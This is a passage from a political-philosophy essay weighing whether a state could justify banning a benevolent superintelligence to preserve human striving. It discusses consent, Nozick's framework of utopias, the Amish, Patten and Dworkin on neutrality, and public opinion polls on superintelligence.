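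Applied to a society, this advice seems to favour waiting. Parliament can repeal a ban next year, whereas people may never be able to undo the effects of a superintelligence. Elena can accept this reason even though she doesn't know what her grandchildren will want, because having the choice would benefit them whatever they wanted.

The risk of lock-in is still some reason for a ban even if the machine is benevolent. Engineers could switch it off, but a society that had long depended on it might no longer be able to live without it. After two generations, there might be no surgeons who could operate unaided, so turning off the machine would kill patients who needed surgery.

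But other things are not equal, because waiting has irreversible effects too. A woman who dies of cancer during the ban does not regain her choice when parliament repeals it. Postponement also makes sense only if people expect to learn something in the meantime, for instance by studying how weaker AI systems affect their users' skills. A permanent ban would defeat the purpose, since it would deny superintelligence to later generations who wanted it. This reason therefore supports at most a ban that expires unless parliament renews it, perhaps every ten years.

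The minister must also count both the options that would be lost under a ban and those that might be lost without one. A superintelligence might end the option of doing difficult work that strangers depend on, while a ban would withhold the option of living in good health to 150. If he counted only the first as a loss to later generations, he would be ranking their options by his own ideal. He could not decide by predicting what they will think, because they may be equally glad of whichever choice was made, having grown up with its results.

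### Consent as a ground for a ban

The minister could instead argue that nobody may transform everyone's life without asking them. This is the idea behind the Declaration's demand for strong public support. People might refuse because they fear for their jobs or their religion, or just because they like the world as it is, and the argument holds in each case. Elena can accept the principle because it would also protect her from changes that she hated. The argument applies even if the machine is benevolent, since people are entitled to refuse large benefits.

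Consent therefore meets both conditions, but it is unclear whose consent the builders need. If they need everyone's, a single objector can stop them. By the same principle, Elena could stop the ban by objecting to it. The minister might reply that only a change needs consent, and a ban leaves people as they are. But requiring unanimous consent for every great change would have forbidden railways and the contraceptive pill.

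Asking for the consent of a majority is more realistic. But this is an appeal to democratic authority, since the people who lose the vote have not consented. Rawls's demand for public reasons also still applies on fundamental matters. If most voters refused superintelligence because they considered an easy life shameful, the minister could truthfully tell Elena that the public did not want it. But if she asked why, an honest answer would have to cite the ideal she rejects.

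A national vote also leaves out many of the people affected. Patients abroad might lose a treatment because of an election they could not vote in, and other countries might have to live with a superintelligence they did not want built. Even within one country, consent supports a ban only until the public changes its mind.

| Reason | Could citizens with different ideals accept it? | Does it still apply if the machine is benevolent? | What it supports |
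|---|---|---|---|
| Physical security | Yes | No | A ban until the machine is safe |
| Political equality | Yes | Yes, if a few people control the machine | Public control and equal access |
| Social bases of self-respect | Yes, unless it assumes that people must earn self-respect by achievement | Perhaps, depending on how people react | Equal status first, and a ban only if nothing milder works |
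| Non-domination | Mostly, though it includes a thin view of the good | Yes, if citizens cannot check whoever controls the machine | Shared control |
| Options for later generations | Yes, if it counts the options on both sides | Partly, because people may come to depend on the machine | A delay with regular review |
| Consent of those affected | Yes, but voters may refuse because of a contested ideal | Yes | A ban until the public agrees |

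### Telling a neutral reason from a disguised one

If the minister replaced all his reasons but left his bill unchanged, Elena might suspect that he still wanted the ban because he admired striving. She could test this by asking him to imagine that the good he now appeals to is completely secure, but people have stopped striving anyway. If he would still want the ban, he has not told her his real reason.

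Suppose the ban's defender appeals to self-respect. Elena could ask him to imagine fifty years of surveys in which people who live with a superintelligence respect themselves and one another as much as people do now, although hardly any of them do anything difficult. He might use Kramer's distinction between felt and warranted self-respect to answer that their self-respect is unwarranted because they have done nothing to earn it. But he would then be assuming that people deserve self-respect only if they achieve something, which is very close to the ideal that Elena rejected.

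The same test works for the other reasons. If a supporter of the ban cites domination, a questioner can describe a superintelligence that elected bodies control and can switch off. If he appeals to consent, she can ask whether he would still support the ban if three-quarters of voters wanted superintelligence. She can also reverse the case and imagine that people strive as hard as ever under a superintelligence that one company controls. Someone who really cared about domination would want to stop that company.

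Testing the bill matters more than questioning the minister, because he could have a disguised motive and still have a good argument. Elena can set aside every consideration about striving and ask whether the remaining reasons would justify the same prohibition, with the same duration and penalties. A bill based on consent should specify how the public can lift the ban, and one based on non-domination should exempt a machine under effective public control. The superintelligence clause in the Declaration does well by this standard because it states when the prohibition would end. None of the six reasons could justify a law that permanently banned a safe, publicly controlled superintelligence even after voters had asked for one.

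## Whether people who want different futures could each have theirs

Many opponents of a ban think parliament does not have to choose one future for both Elena and the minister, although the two have argued as if it does. If the law permits superintelligence, Elena can use it and the minister can live without it, so permission seems to favor neither of them. A ban would then be unnecessary, because people who want to strive could go on striving. Supporters of a ban reply that a machine that nearly everyone else uses would change the minister's life even if he never touched it. If they are right, permission, like a ban, would force a way of life on people who reject it.

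### A framework for many utopias

Nozick hoped that people with different ideals could live side by side. In the last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, he asks readers to imagine creating a world whose inhabitants may all leave for worlds they imagine themselves. He calls such a world an *association*. If some inhabitants may not leave for an association they can imagine, he calls their world an *east-berlin*. An association is stable if none of its members can imagine another that they would prefer and believe would last.

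Nobody can create the neighbours they want, so in practice he proposes something more modest. People could found communities of any kind under one legal framework, join any that would admit them, and leave when they liked. He lists Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, Buddha, Henry Ford and about thirty others, and asks whether one kind of life could be best for them all. In his utopia people pursue their own visions, but "no one can impose his own utopian vision upon others". Communities may still be strict with their members. A kibbutz may insist on equal sharing, and a village could expel anyone who consulted a superintelligence.

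Nozick distinguishes *existential* utopians, who only want their kind of community to be available to those who like it, from *missionary* utopians, who hope to persuade everyone, and *imperialistic* utopians, who would use force. In a footnote, he describes someone who believes that one pattern of life is best for everybody, that people as they are will never choose it, and that nothing will improve them. This person concludes that somebody must impose the pattern forever, which is close to the case for a permanent good-life ban. But the minister could say that he would happily be an existential utopian if his way of life could survive next to Elena's, and that he supports a ban only because he doubts it could.

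Nozick admits that real communities face problems imaginary ones do not. Too few people may want a particular community to keep it going. Communities also interfere with one another, moving is expensive, and some leaders may hide the alternatives from their members. Nozick thought the framework needed only a minimal state. *Has Nozick Failed to Give Us Utopia?* reports that Chandran Kukathas denies this. A community that refused superintelligence would probably need more from the state than protection against force and fraud, to judge by the best-known community that refuses modern technology today.

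### What the Amish depend on

The Amish are Christians who travel by horse and buggy and reject many of their neighbours' machines. Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* estimates that 421,200 of them lived in North America in June 2026, 32% more than in 2017. Their population doubles about every 20 years. Few outsiders join, but couples have five or more children on average, and at least 85% of the children join the church as young adults.

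A community can refuse convenient technology for generations without losing most of its young people. The retention rate is weaker evidence that everyone who stays prefers the life, because a young man who leaves has usually never attended high school, and most of the people he knows are staying.

The Amish owe that short schooling partly to the courts. Wisconsin required children to attend school until they were 16, and it convicted three fathers who kept their children at home after the eighth grade. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972) records that the community trained these children informally for rural life. The Court sided with the fathers. According to the passage reprinted in Mormonr's *SCOTUS rules that Amish children don't need to attend public school*, the Amish had shown that missing a year or two of school would not harm the children's health or leave them unable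 to support themselves or act as responsible citizens.

*Wisconsin v. Yoder* would not protect every community that wanted to opt out. Chief Justice Warren Burger stressed that the fathers' objection was religious, and wrote that someone who rejected modern values for philosophical reasons, as Thoreau did at Walden Pond, would have no such claim. A village of atheists who valued striving would therefore need help from legislators. In a partial dissent, reproduced by Teaching American History, Justice William O. Douglas objected that the Court had mostly considered the parents' wishes, even though a child might want to become a pianist or an astronaut.

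The Amish also rely on the society around them for more than exemptions. They sell furniture to outsiders, and many go to ordinary hospitals when they are seriously ill. They refuse to fight, so other people defend them. Elizabethtown College lists affordable farmland, specialised work off the farm, and suitable governments, services and economies among the reasons the Amish start new settlements. They have flourished beside a richer and more powerful society because it trades with them and mostly leaves them alone.

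### Living next to a superintelligence

A community without superintelligence would depend even more on its neighbours' goodwill. It could not defend itself against them, and if they became enormously rich, it might be unable to afford land. Parliament could reserve land for it and give it a constitutional right to be left alone. That right might be secure if the superintelligence were benevolent and under public control, but if one company controlled it, the community could live as it liked only as long as the company's directors allowed it.

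Medicine would be a harder problem. Suppose a girl in the village has leukaemia and the machine's cure is available ten miles away. If the villagers accept the cure, they resemble the Amish, who refuse tractors but not surgery, and their own medical researchers no longer have a reason to look for a cure. If they refuse it, she dies. Courts order blood transfusions for children whose parents object on religious grounds, and the Supreme Court excused Amish children from high school partly because missing it did not harm their health. A state that applied the same test would send the girl to hospital. Adults could refuse the cure for themselves, but the village could not expect the law to protect it if it withheld the machine's medicine from its children.

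With that exception, such a village seems possible. It would help people who want to do difficult things but do not trust themselves to resist letting a machine do them. A novelist could live where nobody had a machine that could finish her chapter, and a string quartet could find musicians who still practised. The novelist could leave if she changed her mind.

### A country of 1,000 people

An example with invented numbers shows whose plans would survive under each policy. Suppose a country has 1,000 citizens, each with one plan for life. Five hundred, including Elena, want the health and free time that a superintelligence would bring. Another 300 want hard tasks of their own and don't mind whether anybody needs the results. The last 200, including the carpenter and the medical researcher, want to be needed, meaning that strangers depend on their work and have no better way to get what it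 provides.

If parliament bans superintelligence, the 500 do not get what they want and everybody else carries on. If parliament permits it and does nothing more, the 500 get what they want and the 200 do not. Suppose that 60 of the 300 also fail, because they give in to temptation or cannot find enough companions. Protected communities would prevent those 60 failures.

| Policy (invented numbers) | Want the benefits (500) | Want hard tasks (300) | Want to be needed (200) | Plans that survive |
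|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | 0 | 300 | 200 | 500 |
| Permission | 500 | 240 | 0 | 740 |
| Permission with protected communities | 500 | 300 | 0 | 800 |

Every policy defeats somebody's plan, so none is neutral in effect. Which policy saves more plans depends on how many people hold each one. If *a* people want the benefits of superintelligence, *b* want hard tasks and *c* want to be needed, a ban saves *b* + *c* plans, while allowing superintelligence with protected communities saves *a* + *b*, which is more whenever *a* is greater than *c*. If only 200 people wanted the benefits, 300 wanted hard tasks and 500 wanted to be needed, a ban would save 800 plans and allowing superintelligence with protected communities would save 500.

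The number of people who want hard tasks doesn't affect this comparison, because once they have somewhere to pursue them, a ban gives them nothing more. This is surprising, since people who love difficulty seem like natural supporters of a ban. Their number matters only if parliament provides no communities. Permission then saves *a* + 0.8*b* plans, which is more than a ban saves only if *a* is greater than *c* + 0.2*b* (260 in the original example).

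Counting plans also leaves out how much each person loses. Suppose 30 of the 1,000 have a fatal disease that only a superintelligence could cure, and the disease is equally common among people with each kind of plan. A ban then saves only 485 plans, because nine of the people who want hard tasks and six of those who want to be needed die early. Those 15 people lose far more than their plans. Some would also reject deciding by totals at all. For Nozick, no majority could justify stopping the engineer.

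### Why a separate community cannot make people needed

The 200 could found their own village, where the doctor's patients would die without her. But the adults could leave for the hospital over the hill. They would need the doctor only because they kept refusing the hospital, just as a football team needs a goalkeeper only because everyone has agreed to play football.

Many people might be content with that. When Amish men raise a neighbour's barn by hand, presumably he feels grateful and they feel useful, even though a crane could do the job. But the Amish want to be needed by people who share their way of life, whereas the 200 want to be needed by people who have no better option. Parliament cannot arrange that by giving a village land or money, because neither changes what is available outside it.

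Parliament could instead ban superintelligence everywhere except in one licensed territory. If people could move freely, this would be almost the same policy as permission with protected communities, except that Elena would have to move instead of the quartet. The 200 would still lose, because patients would drive to the territory for treatment.

A complete ban succeeds where the village fails because no patient can leave for a place that has the machine. The 200 can carry out their plan only if everyone else lives in what Nozick calls an "east-berlin", a community its members may not leave. He would not accept this, since he says that a man who wants to live differently from all his neighbours has "no right that the others cooperate in making his nonconformity feasible". Elena could likewise tell the carpenter that a right to make tables does not include a right to be her only source of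 them.

Still, the carpenter is asking for something Nozick finds attractive. Nozick thinks nobody would choose to be a "queen bee" among inferior people who depended on her. He expects a stable association to contain people with varied talents, each "of great use or delight to the others". Most people today are useful and delightful to somebody. After a superintelligence arrived, they could still delight one another, but the carpenter would find it much harder to be useful to strangers.

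### Equal treatment with unequal results

Unequal results do not prove that the state has treated anyone unfairly. In *Liberal Neutrality* (2012), Alan Patten proposes *neutrality of treatment*, which requires a state to be equally accommodating towards rival conceptions of the good. The standard concerns neither the reasons for a law nor its effects. A state that meets it is like a philanthropist who gives two projects the same amount of money, rather than whatever each needs to succeed equally well.

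Patten gives the example of a town that opens a field to any team sport. Many residents want to play softball and only a handful want to play cricket, so the softball players get their games and the cricketers can never form a team. He thinks the town has treated them equally, since it gave both groups the same permission. The 200 resemble the cricketers, because their plan also needs other people to take part. If the town banned softball, some softball players might take up cricket, but few people would call that fair.

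A supporter of the ban could say that it treats everyone equally too, because nobody may build a superintelligence. Patten answers a similar argument about a special tax on lacrosse. Anyone can avoid the tax by choosing another sport, but it still burdens an activity that only some people value. He objects that it denies those people a fair opportunity for *self-determination*, by which he means pursuing the conception of the good they actually hold. A good-life ban would put a much heavier burden on Elena.

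Permitting the machine passes Patten's test only if the state does not favour its users in other ways. Patten describes three ways for a state to stay neutral. It can apply general rules and otherwise keep out. It can provide services that almost every way of life uses, such as fire brigades. Or it can give comparable help to each group separately, as when a town builds both a skateboard park and a swimming pool. Using the machine in public hospitals would fit the second, because nearly everyone wants to be healthy. Protected communities would fit the third. If the government paid for data centres but refused to reserve any land for the quartet, it would be favouring the machine's users over the quartet.

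The comparison with cricket is unfair to the carpenter in one respect, because people need his tables now, whereas the cricketers never had a team. Patten describes this sort of loss in discussing governments that try to improve their citizens. If a policy persuades some people to give up a way of life, those who keep to it may find it more expensive and less rewarding, because the institutions that supported it have weakened. He counts this against the policy. Permitting superintelligence would do something similar to the carpenter, but through his customers' choices rather than an official effort to change them.

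Patten thinks people cannot complain of unfairness merely because their conception of the good is unpopular or hard to fulfil, if the state has treated them equally. He admits this depends on a contested view of justice, on which the state owes people fair shares of resources, not equal success. Even on his view, neutrality is a strong reason, but other reasons can outweigh it. The carpenter could therefore argue that his loss is serious enough to justify unequal treatment, but he would be asking for an exception that disadvantages people who might die without the machine.

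### Protecting a rich culture

Ronald Dworkin, who defended liberal neutrality, also thought a state may spend taxes on art. In "Can a Liberal State Support Art?" (1985), he distinguishes particular works from the cultural structure that makes them possible. A language is part of that structure. If people forgot the words and conventions that novelists use, later generations would lose the chance to write or enjoy novels and might not know what they had lost. Dworkin wants a structure "that multiplies distinct possibilities or opportunities of value", and he thinks people should look after it for those who come later. The state can do this without declaring opera better than football, since it gives people more to choose from and leaves the choice to them.

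The culture people inherit also includes ideas about striving, such as apprenticeship, discovery and vocation. After two generations with a superintelligence, these ideas might mean as little to most people as chivalry does now. Dworkin's argument would support public money for unaided research, workshops and protected communities that keep such practices alive. Taxpayers who never use them might object, as people who dislike opera already object to subsidising it. Dworkin would answer that a richer cultural structure benefits them indirectly, but this is easier to believe of a language than of a workshop they never visit.

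Dworkin's argument for subsidies gives much weaker support to a ban. A subsidy adds an option and costs other people a little tax, but a ban removes every option that only a superintelligence could provide. An official who thought the culture would still be richer without superintelligence might soon be relying on the minister's ideal. Dworkin also preferred indirect support, such as tax relief for donors, and wanted the state to aim at diversity and innovation rather than at what officials consider excellent.

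### Losses that regulators do not count

A government that permitted superintelligence might not notice what the 200 had lost. Swierstra and te Molder (2012), in *Risk and soft impacts*, argue that technology policymakers in liberal, pluralistic societies concentrate on risks, which they treat as "hard" impacts that seem factual and neutral, and dismiss other changes as "soft", which makes them sound emotional and partisan. An impact usually counts as hard if people agree that it is harmful, can measure it, and can trace it directly to the technology. A poisonous additive meets all three conditions, but a change in how people think about work meets none, so governments tend to leave it to private choice.

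This habit makes permitting superintelligence look more neutral than it is. A benevolent superintelligence has, by assumption, no harmful hard impacts. The deaths that a ban would cause are hard impacts that anyone can estimate. The carpenter's loss is a soft impact, so the comparison would omit it, even though he is one of 200 people whose plans have failed.

Private choice also works badly for him. Elena and the novelist can each decide whether to use the machine, but he cannot make other people need his tables. Cars had a similar effect on people who preferred to walk. Nobody forced them to drive, but once their neighbours drove, the shops moved to the edge of town.

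Liberals have good reason to be cautious about soft impacts, because citizens disagree about whether they are bad. In *Identifying the normative challenges posed by technology's 'soft' impacts*, Swierstra accepts that these impacts are morally ambiguous, since technology and morality shape each other. People today mostly admire the researcher for wishing to be needed, but people who grew up with a superintelligence might find her wish rather sinister, because it could come true only if strangers were ill. Neither generation could judge from outside its own experience. However, Swierstra also argues that affluent societies should no longer ignore soft impacts, and a society with a superintelligence would be more affluent than any before it.

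If parliament did count the carpenter's loss, it could still permit superintelligence but introduce it gradually. He formed his plan when people needed carpenters, whereas a child born later could form a different one. Parliament could therefore keep superintelligence out of furniture-making until carpenters of his age had retired, which would only make tables cost more for a while. It could allow its use in hospitals at once, because delaying new medicines would kill people, but the medical researcher would then not get the protection the carpenter had.

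## What people say they want, and how much it should count

In the imaginary country of 1,000 citizens, whether to ban superintelligence depended mostly on how many people wanted what it would bring and how many wanted to be needed. Pollsters have not counted how many real people want each of these things. But they have asked about superintelligence since at least 2017, and Elena and the minister could each cite results that support their side.

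### Hopes for cures and fears of dependence

*Superintelligence survey* (Tegmark, 2017) reports answers from 14,866 people who filled in a questionnaire on the Future of Life Institute's website. Tegmark first told them that machine intelligence might amplify what people love about civilisation, but that some worried the machines would end up controlling us. He then asked whether they wanted "general intelligence far beyond human level". The respondents were volunteers, many of them presumably readers of his book *Life 3.0*, so even a large majority would tell us little about the public. Those who said no may also have feared losing control rather than losing their purpose.

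Tegmark also asked people which of 12 futures they preferred. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn 2017) describes them, including several in which the superintelligence is more or less benevolent. Under a "benevolent dictator", everybody knows that an AI runs society, and most people think this is good. A "protector god" makes people happy but hides from them and intervenes only in ways that preserve their feeling of control. Someone who preferred the protector god would seem to value feeling in charge, since the machine has the power either way.

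The futures without superintelligence were much less attractive. Apart from human self-destruction, the only options were "1984", a surveillance state that bans some AI research, and "reversion", a return to a pre-technological society like that of the Amish. Nobody could choose an ordinary democracy with a law against superintelligence, which is what the minister wants.

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has published a survey with a far better sample (Anthropic 2026). YouGov polled 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over in November and December 2025 and weighted the results to match the population. People chose their top three hopes for AI from a list of 17. Curing diseases such as cancer or Alzheimer's came first, at 48%, and helping people with disabilities came second, at 36%. Only 23% chose making life easier in general. Elena would probably choose both cures and an easier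 life, but more Americans seem to share her hope for her father than her hope for free time.

These were hopes for AI of any kind, and narrower medical AI might fulfil the most popular one. The list also had no option for people who would rather do without. A supporter of the ban could have ticked "curing disease" and still thought that it did not justify building superintelligence.

The same people said which of 20 possible harms worried them. The top two were job loss (64%) and cognitive dependency, which means people becoming unable to think for themselves (56%). Anthropic counted anybody who was at least somewhat worried, so these figures don't show that more people fear dependence than hope for cures.

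A less prominent result is more relevant to the carpenter. Nearly half of the respondents wanted no AI involvement in their own jobs, even for the tasks they thought AI did best, such as research and data analysis. They may have been protecting their wages. The better they thought AI performed a task, the more willing they were to accept it, so their resistance might weaken as AI improves.

Anthropic would benefit if people associated AI with cures, but it also published the finding that only 15% of Americans trust AI companies to decide how the technology is developed and used. *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), an academic survey from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, also found mixed feelings. In it, 45.4% of Americans agreed that using AI in science and technology would make life better for the average person, and 34.9% agreed that it would make life worse. Yet 59.4% agreed that it would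 "cross boundaries that should not be crossed". A person can expect a technology to help people and still think it goes too far without contradicting themselves, and this is roughly the minister's position.

### What people mean when they trust a chatbot

The Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that wants the public to have more say over AI, regularly surveys about 1,000 people from some 70 countries. Two of its reports differ on a figure that makes people sound eager to hand over power. *Democracy and AI* reports that 58% agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than local elected representatives, but *How the World Lives with AI* gives 37% for almost the same claim and 58% for the share who trust chatbots more than their representatives.

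The claim that 58% expect better decisions from AI almost certainly comes from confusing two survey questions. Tech and Social Cohesion's *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders* describes the project's fourth round, in which 58% trusted their chatbot to act in their best interests and 28% trusted elected officials to do so. When the project asked whether AI could make better decisions than government representatives, 38% agreed. The Collective Intelligence Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* reports the same 38% for the sixth round.

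Even the claim that 58% trust chatbots *more* than their elected officials goes beyond the data, which compare the share who trust chatbots with the share who trust officials. Some people trust both, so we can conclude only that at least 30% trusted their chatbot and did not trust their elected officials. The share who trust their chatbot also varies. The Collective Intelligence Project's *People are relying on AI for emotional support* combines three survey rounds and puts it at 50%.

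Some people favored government by machine before today's chatbots existed. In January 2019, researchers at Spain's IE University surveyed 2,500 adults in seven European countries, and a quarter said they would rather have AI than politicians guide decisions about how to govern their country, according to the World Economic Forum's *Would AI be better at governing than politicians?* Later surveys differ too much from this one in their questions and countries to show that support has grown.

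People can believe that a machine would make better decisions without wanting it to decide. In the Collective Intelligence Project's ninth round, which had 1,103 participants from 69 countries, 36.6% again thought AI could make better decisions than elected representatives, but only 3.7% wanted an AI to make their community's decisions for them. Few wanted a human to do it either (8.4%), so the low figure for AI doesn't simply reflect hostility to machines. About half (49.7%) wanted an AI to help them understand the issues while they decided for themselves.

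The project then asked people to assume that AI decides more accurately than humans. Even so, 65.8% said it should never decide the rules everyone lives under, and 70.6% said it should never set a criminal sentence. Rabbi Yoshua held the same position, that a voice may be right and still have no authority. In every demographic group, at least 45% of participants agreed that humans should decide because they are the ones affected.

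These are the best figures for anyone who values collective self-rule, but the project recruited its participants online, and 67% of them were under 35. The project says its results are not a nationally representative poll. It has taken money from the Future of Life Institute and works with Anthropic and OpenAI, so it has ties to both sides of the argument. *Is it ok for politicians to use AI?* finds a similar pattern in Britain and Japan, where people accept that legislators may use AI as a tool but strongly resist handing decisions over to it.

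None of this amounts to support for a ban. Reserving lawmaking for humans would give these people what they want, if such a limit could last.

### Polls that favour prohibition

The Future of Life Institute also surveyed 2,000 American adults directly about superintelligence between September 29 and October 5, 2025, and published the results three days before it released the Statement on Superintelligence. *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 64% thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5% wanted it developed as quickly as possible.

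The difference between "not until it is safe" and "never" is crucial for a good-life ban, but the institute combines the two answers for superhuman AI. It reports them separately for expert-level AI, which is less powerful, and there 40% chose "not until it is safe" and 17% chose "never". If the answers split in the same proportion for superhuman AI, about 19% of Americans would say "never". The real share could easily be higher, since superhuman AI is more alarming.

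The institute also asked people to rate reasons for not developing advanced AI. They gave the highest ratings to extinction, enfeeblement and the concentration of power. Enfeeblement is close to the minister's worry, so its high rating suggests that many people besides philosophers care about the good life. But people could rate a reason highly without thinking it would justify a ban by itself. The Future of Life Institute (2025) notes in the full report that majorities considered the benefits good reasons to develop AI and the risks good reasons not to.

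A second poll tested the principles of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*. The Future of Life Institute surveyed 1,004 likely voters on February 19 and 20, 2026, with a margin of error of 4.7 percentage points. Its *New Poll* (2026) reports that 69% supported the Declaration's conditional ban on superintelligence and 9% opposed it. The detailed results, in the institute's *AI Principles* (2026), are less decisive. Only 45% agreed strongly, while 24% agreed somewhat. Another 24% were not sure, compared with 14% on whether powerful AI needs an off-switch.

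The format probably raised agreement as well. People in surveys tend to agree with whatever statement they are given, and this one appeared under the heading "Keeping Humans in Charge". Respondents had already read six pairs of statements about AI, each with one side in favour of human control or stronger safeguards. The pairs at least presented both sides, but they combined many issues. For example, 73% chose a statement that AI should not replace the relationships that make life meaningful. The same statement called for protecting children, testing chatbots and labelling AI, and a voter might have chosen it for any of these reasons.

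PC Gamer reported a poll by another campaigning group, the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, which favours early regulation. The headline was *63% of surveyed Americans want government legislation to prevent super intelligent AI from ever being achieved*. If the poll used the words "from ever being achieved", many more people want a permanent ban than the 17% who said "never" to expert-level AI. But "ever" probably comes from a journalist summarising a question about preventing superintelligence through regulation.

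People also give different answers when they have to set priorities. In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 poll, 64% wanted an immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe. A few weeks later, Anthropic asked Americans to choose the three best ways of making AI serve humanity, and 27% chose slowing its development for safety, while 47% chose legal liability for companies. The two results are compatible, since people may approve of a pause and still want other things more. But each organisation asked a question whose answer suited it fairly well.

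### The question that the polls leave out

None of these polls measures whether people would want the state to forbid superintelligence even if it were safe, controllable and good for their health and wealth. People who want a ban until superintelligence is safe have not said what they would want afterwards. Those who answer "never" may think, as Stop AI does, that nobody can ever prove it safe, or may object on religious grounds, and perhaps only a few of them are thinking of striving.

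The Collective Intelligence Project's question about accuracy comes closest to testing what people think of a benevolent machine, because people who reject a more accurate legislator cannot be worried about its mistakes. But an accurate machine could still serve a tyrant, so accuracy is only part of benevolence. The question was also about what the machine should be allowed to do, not whether anyone should be allowed to build it.

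Pollsters could design a better poll by describing a machine that cured most diseases and stayed under the control of elected bodies, but left few people doing work that anybody needed, and then asking whether the government should permit it, and why. Respondents might still doubt that the machine was safe, even if told it was. Pollsters could check by asking how dangerous respondents had imagined it to be, and by looking separately at the answers of those who had accepted that it was safe. Answers to a hypothetical question would still be a weak guide to what people would want once a relative needed the cure.

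Without such a poll, the minister can't claim that the public supports a good-life ban, and his opponents can't claim that the public would welcome a benevolent superintelligence. Even a perfect poll wouldn't settle how much people's wishes should count.

### Whether a ban can improve a life that its owner would rather change

Even if a perfect poll found that 70% of citizens wanted the ban so that everyone would keep striving, it would not follow that the ban was good for Elena. Ronald Dworkin explains why in *Sovereign Virtue* (2000). On what he calls the additive view of the good life, a person's life can be good whatever she thinks of it, and her approval makes it better. On the constitutive view, which Dworkin holds, nothing makes a person's life more successful unless she endorses it. This requirement is the *endorsement constraint*, and Kymlicka's objection to coercive perfectionism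 is a version of it.

Dworkin means success in living, not comfort. A painkiller can comfort a patient who disapproves of painkillers, but Dworkin compares living well to responding skilfully to a challenge, and someone who is pushed through the motions is not responding to one. Praying because the police are watching does not enrich a man's religious life. Likewise, parliament would not make Elena's night shifts an achievement by ensuring that somebody still needed her to pack boxes.

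The minister might say that Elena will thank him later. Dworkin accepts that a child whose parents make him practise the piano may grow up to love it, and that the coercion has then done him good. But he requires the coercion to be mild and short enough not to damage the child's life if he never does. A permanent ban fails this test because it would last for all of Elena's working years, even if she never came to agree with it.

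The minister could think instead of her grandchildren, who would grow up under the ban and probably endorse the life of effort they knew. Dworkin distrusts approval produced this way. He discusses governments that hide bad options instead of punishing people who choose them, and denies that a challenge becomes more valuable when others have simplified it in advance. But a ban need not hide superintelligence from Elena's grandchildren, who could read about it and campaign for it. If they had heard the arguments and still preferred a life of effort, their endorsement would seem genuine.

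The endorsement constraint may also be too strong. Imagine a doctor who has saved hundreds of patients but thinks she wasted her life because she should have been a painter. Most people would say that her life went better than she believes. Bradford's and Hurka's theories imply the same, because her work was difficult and did a great deal of good. The example is compatible with a weaker principle, that people benefit less from goods they reject. That principle would still count against the minister's case, because he needs the value of striving to outweigh health and leisure in the lives of people who don't care for striving.

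Each person's endorsement counts only toward what is good for that person. If 700 out of 1,000 citizens surveyed endorse a life of effort, the ban may be good for those 700, but their answers cannot make it good for the other 300. The same constraint applies to the benefits of superintelligence, so endless leisure would do little for a man who despised it. But the case for permitting superintelligence does not depend on claiming that it improves his life.

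### Wishes about other people's lives

Ireland's 1937 constitution prohibited divorce. In a 1986 referendum, about 63% of voters chose to keep the prohibition. Presumably most of them did not want to divorce, and so were voting mainly on what other couples could do.

In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), Dworkin distinguishes *personal preferences*, which are for one's own enjoyment of some good or opportunity, from *external preferences*, which are for other people to have or not have some good or opportunity. He thinks a government that tries to satisfy as many preferences as possible treats citizens equally only if it leaves out the external ones.

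He gives the example of a town that can afford either a swimming pool or a theatre. Suppose many people who never swim support the pool because they admire athletes and think actors frivolous. If the town counts their support, the swimmers' plans get extra weight, and the theatregoers lose partly because their neighbours think poorly of them.

Among the 1,000 citizens, personal preferences favour permission with protected communities over a ban by 500 to 200. The other 300 want hard tasks and can carry on with them under either policy, so they have no personal stake in the choice. But if all 300 support a ban because they think everyone ought to strive, their votes produce a tie.

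The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected in 1979 that this is not double counting. A man who admires athletes has a wish of his own, and a town that counts that wish counts him once. If the town ignored it, his opinion would not count. Dworkin's later version of the argument avoids this problem. He says that a procedure meant to give everyone's plans equal weight contradicts itself if it also counts the belief that some people's plans deserve less. His argument applies to the 300 if they think Elena's plan is unworthy, but not if they worry that she will be unhappy.

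Leaving out external preferences would also weaken the evidence on Elena's side. Her wish for her father's cure is external by Dworkin's definition, and so is a healthy 20-year-old's hope that AI will cure Alzheimer's. The share of people who hoped for cures, 48%, would have been considerably smaller if Anthropic had counted only those who expected to need one. This matters less than it seems, because her father has a very strong personal preference for staying alive, which would still count.

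The carpenter is harder to classify. He wants something for himself, to be needed, but he can have it only if strangers have no better source of tables. Dworkin recognises that personal preferences sometimes depend on external ones, as when a white student wants to attend a particular law school because it admits only white students. The carpenter doesn't despise anybody, and he would be delighted to find work that was needed and didn't deprive his customers. It seems fairest to count his wish as personal, even though it requires a sacrifice from others. If parliament ignored his wish, nobody in the example would have a personal reason to support the ban.

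Existing polls do not separate the two kinds of preference, but Anthropic's results hint that many people who worry about cognitive dependency are worried mainly about others, such as their students. Only about a fifth of those who worried would feel significantly disrupted if AI became unavailable tomorrow, compared with about a third of those who did not. Educators were also among the most worried occupational groups. The results could also be explained by people who feared becoming dependent keeping away from AI. A teacher's concern for her students' judgment is an external preference that few parliaments would want to ignore.

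Someone who supported Ireland's ban on divorce could also reply that divorce changes marriage for everybody. Once divorce is legal, no couple can enter a legally permanent marriage. This reply has the same form as the carpenter's complaint that other people's use of a machine changes what his own work means. Dworkin's distinction does not refute the reply, because a couple can want a permanent marriage for themselves.

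### Sour grapes

In the fable, a fox that cannot reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) is about people who do the same. Their preferences are *adaptive* if they have come to want only what they can get, without choosing or noticing the change. Elster contrasts them with people who deliberately train themselves to want less. He argues that a society should not treat adaptive preferences as a sound basis for its decisions, because satisfying them may only confirm the limits that produced them.

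Martha Nussbaum describes more serious cases in *Women and Human Development* (2000). Some of the poor Indian women she writes about put up with violent husbands or lower pay than men because they saw these as a normal part of a woman's life. In one desert area, women did not regard themselves as malnourished until they learned about malnutrition from a government programme. A survey before the programme might have found them reasonably satisfied.

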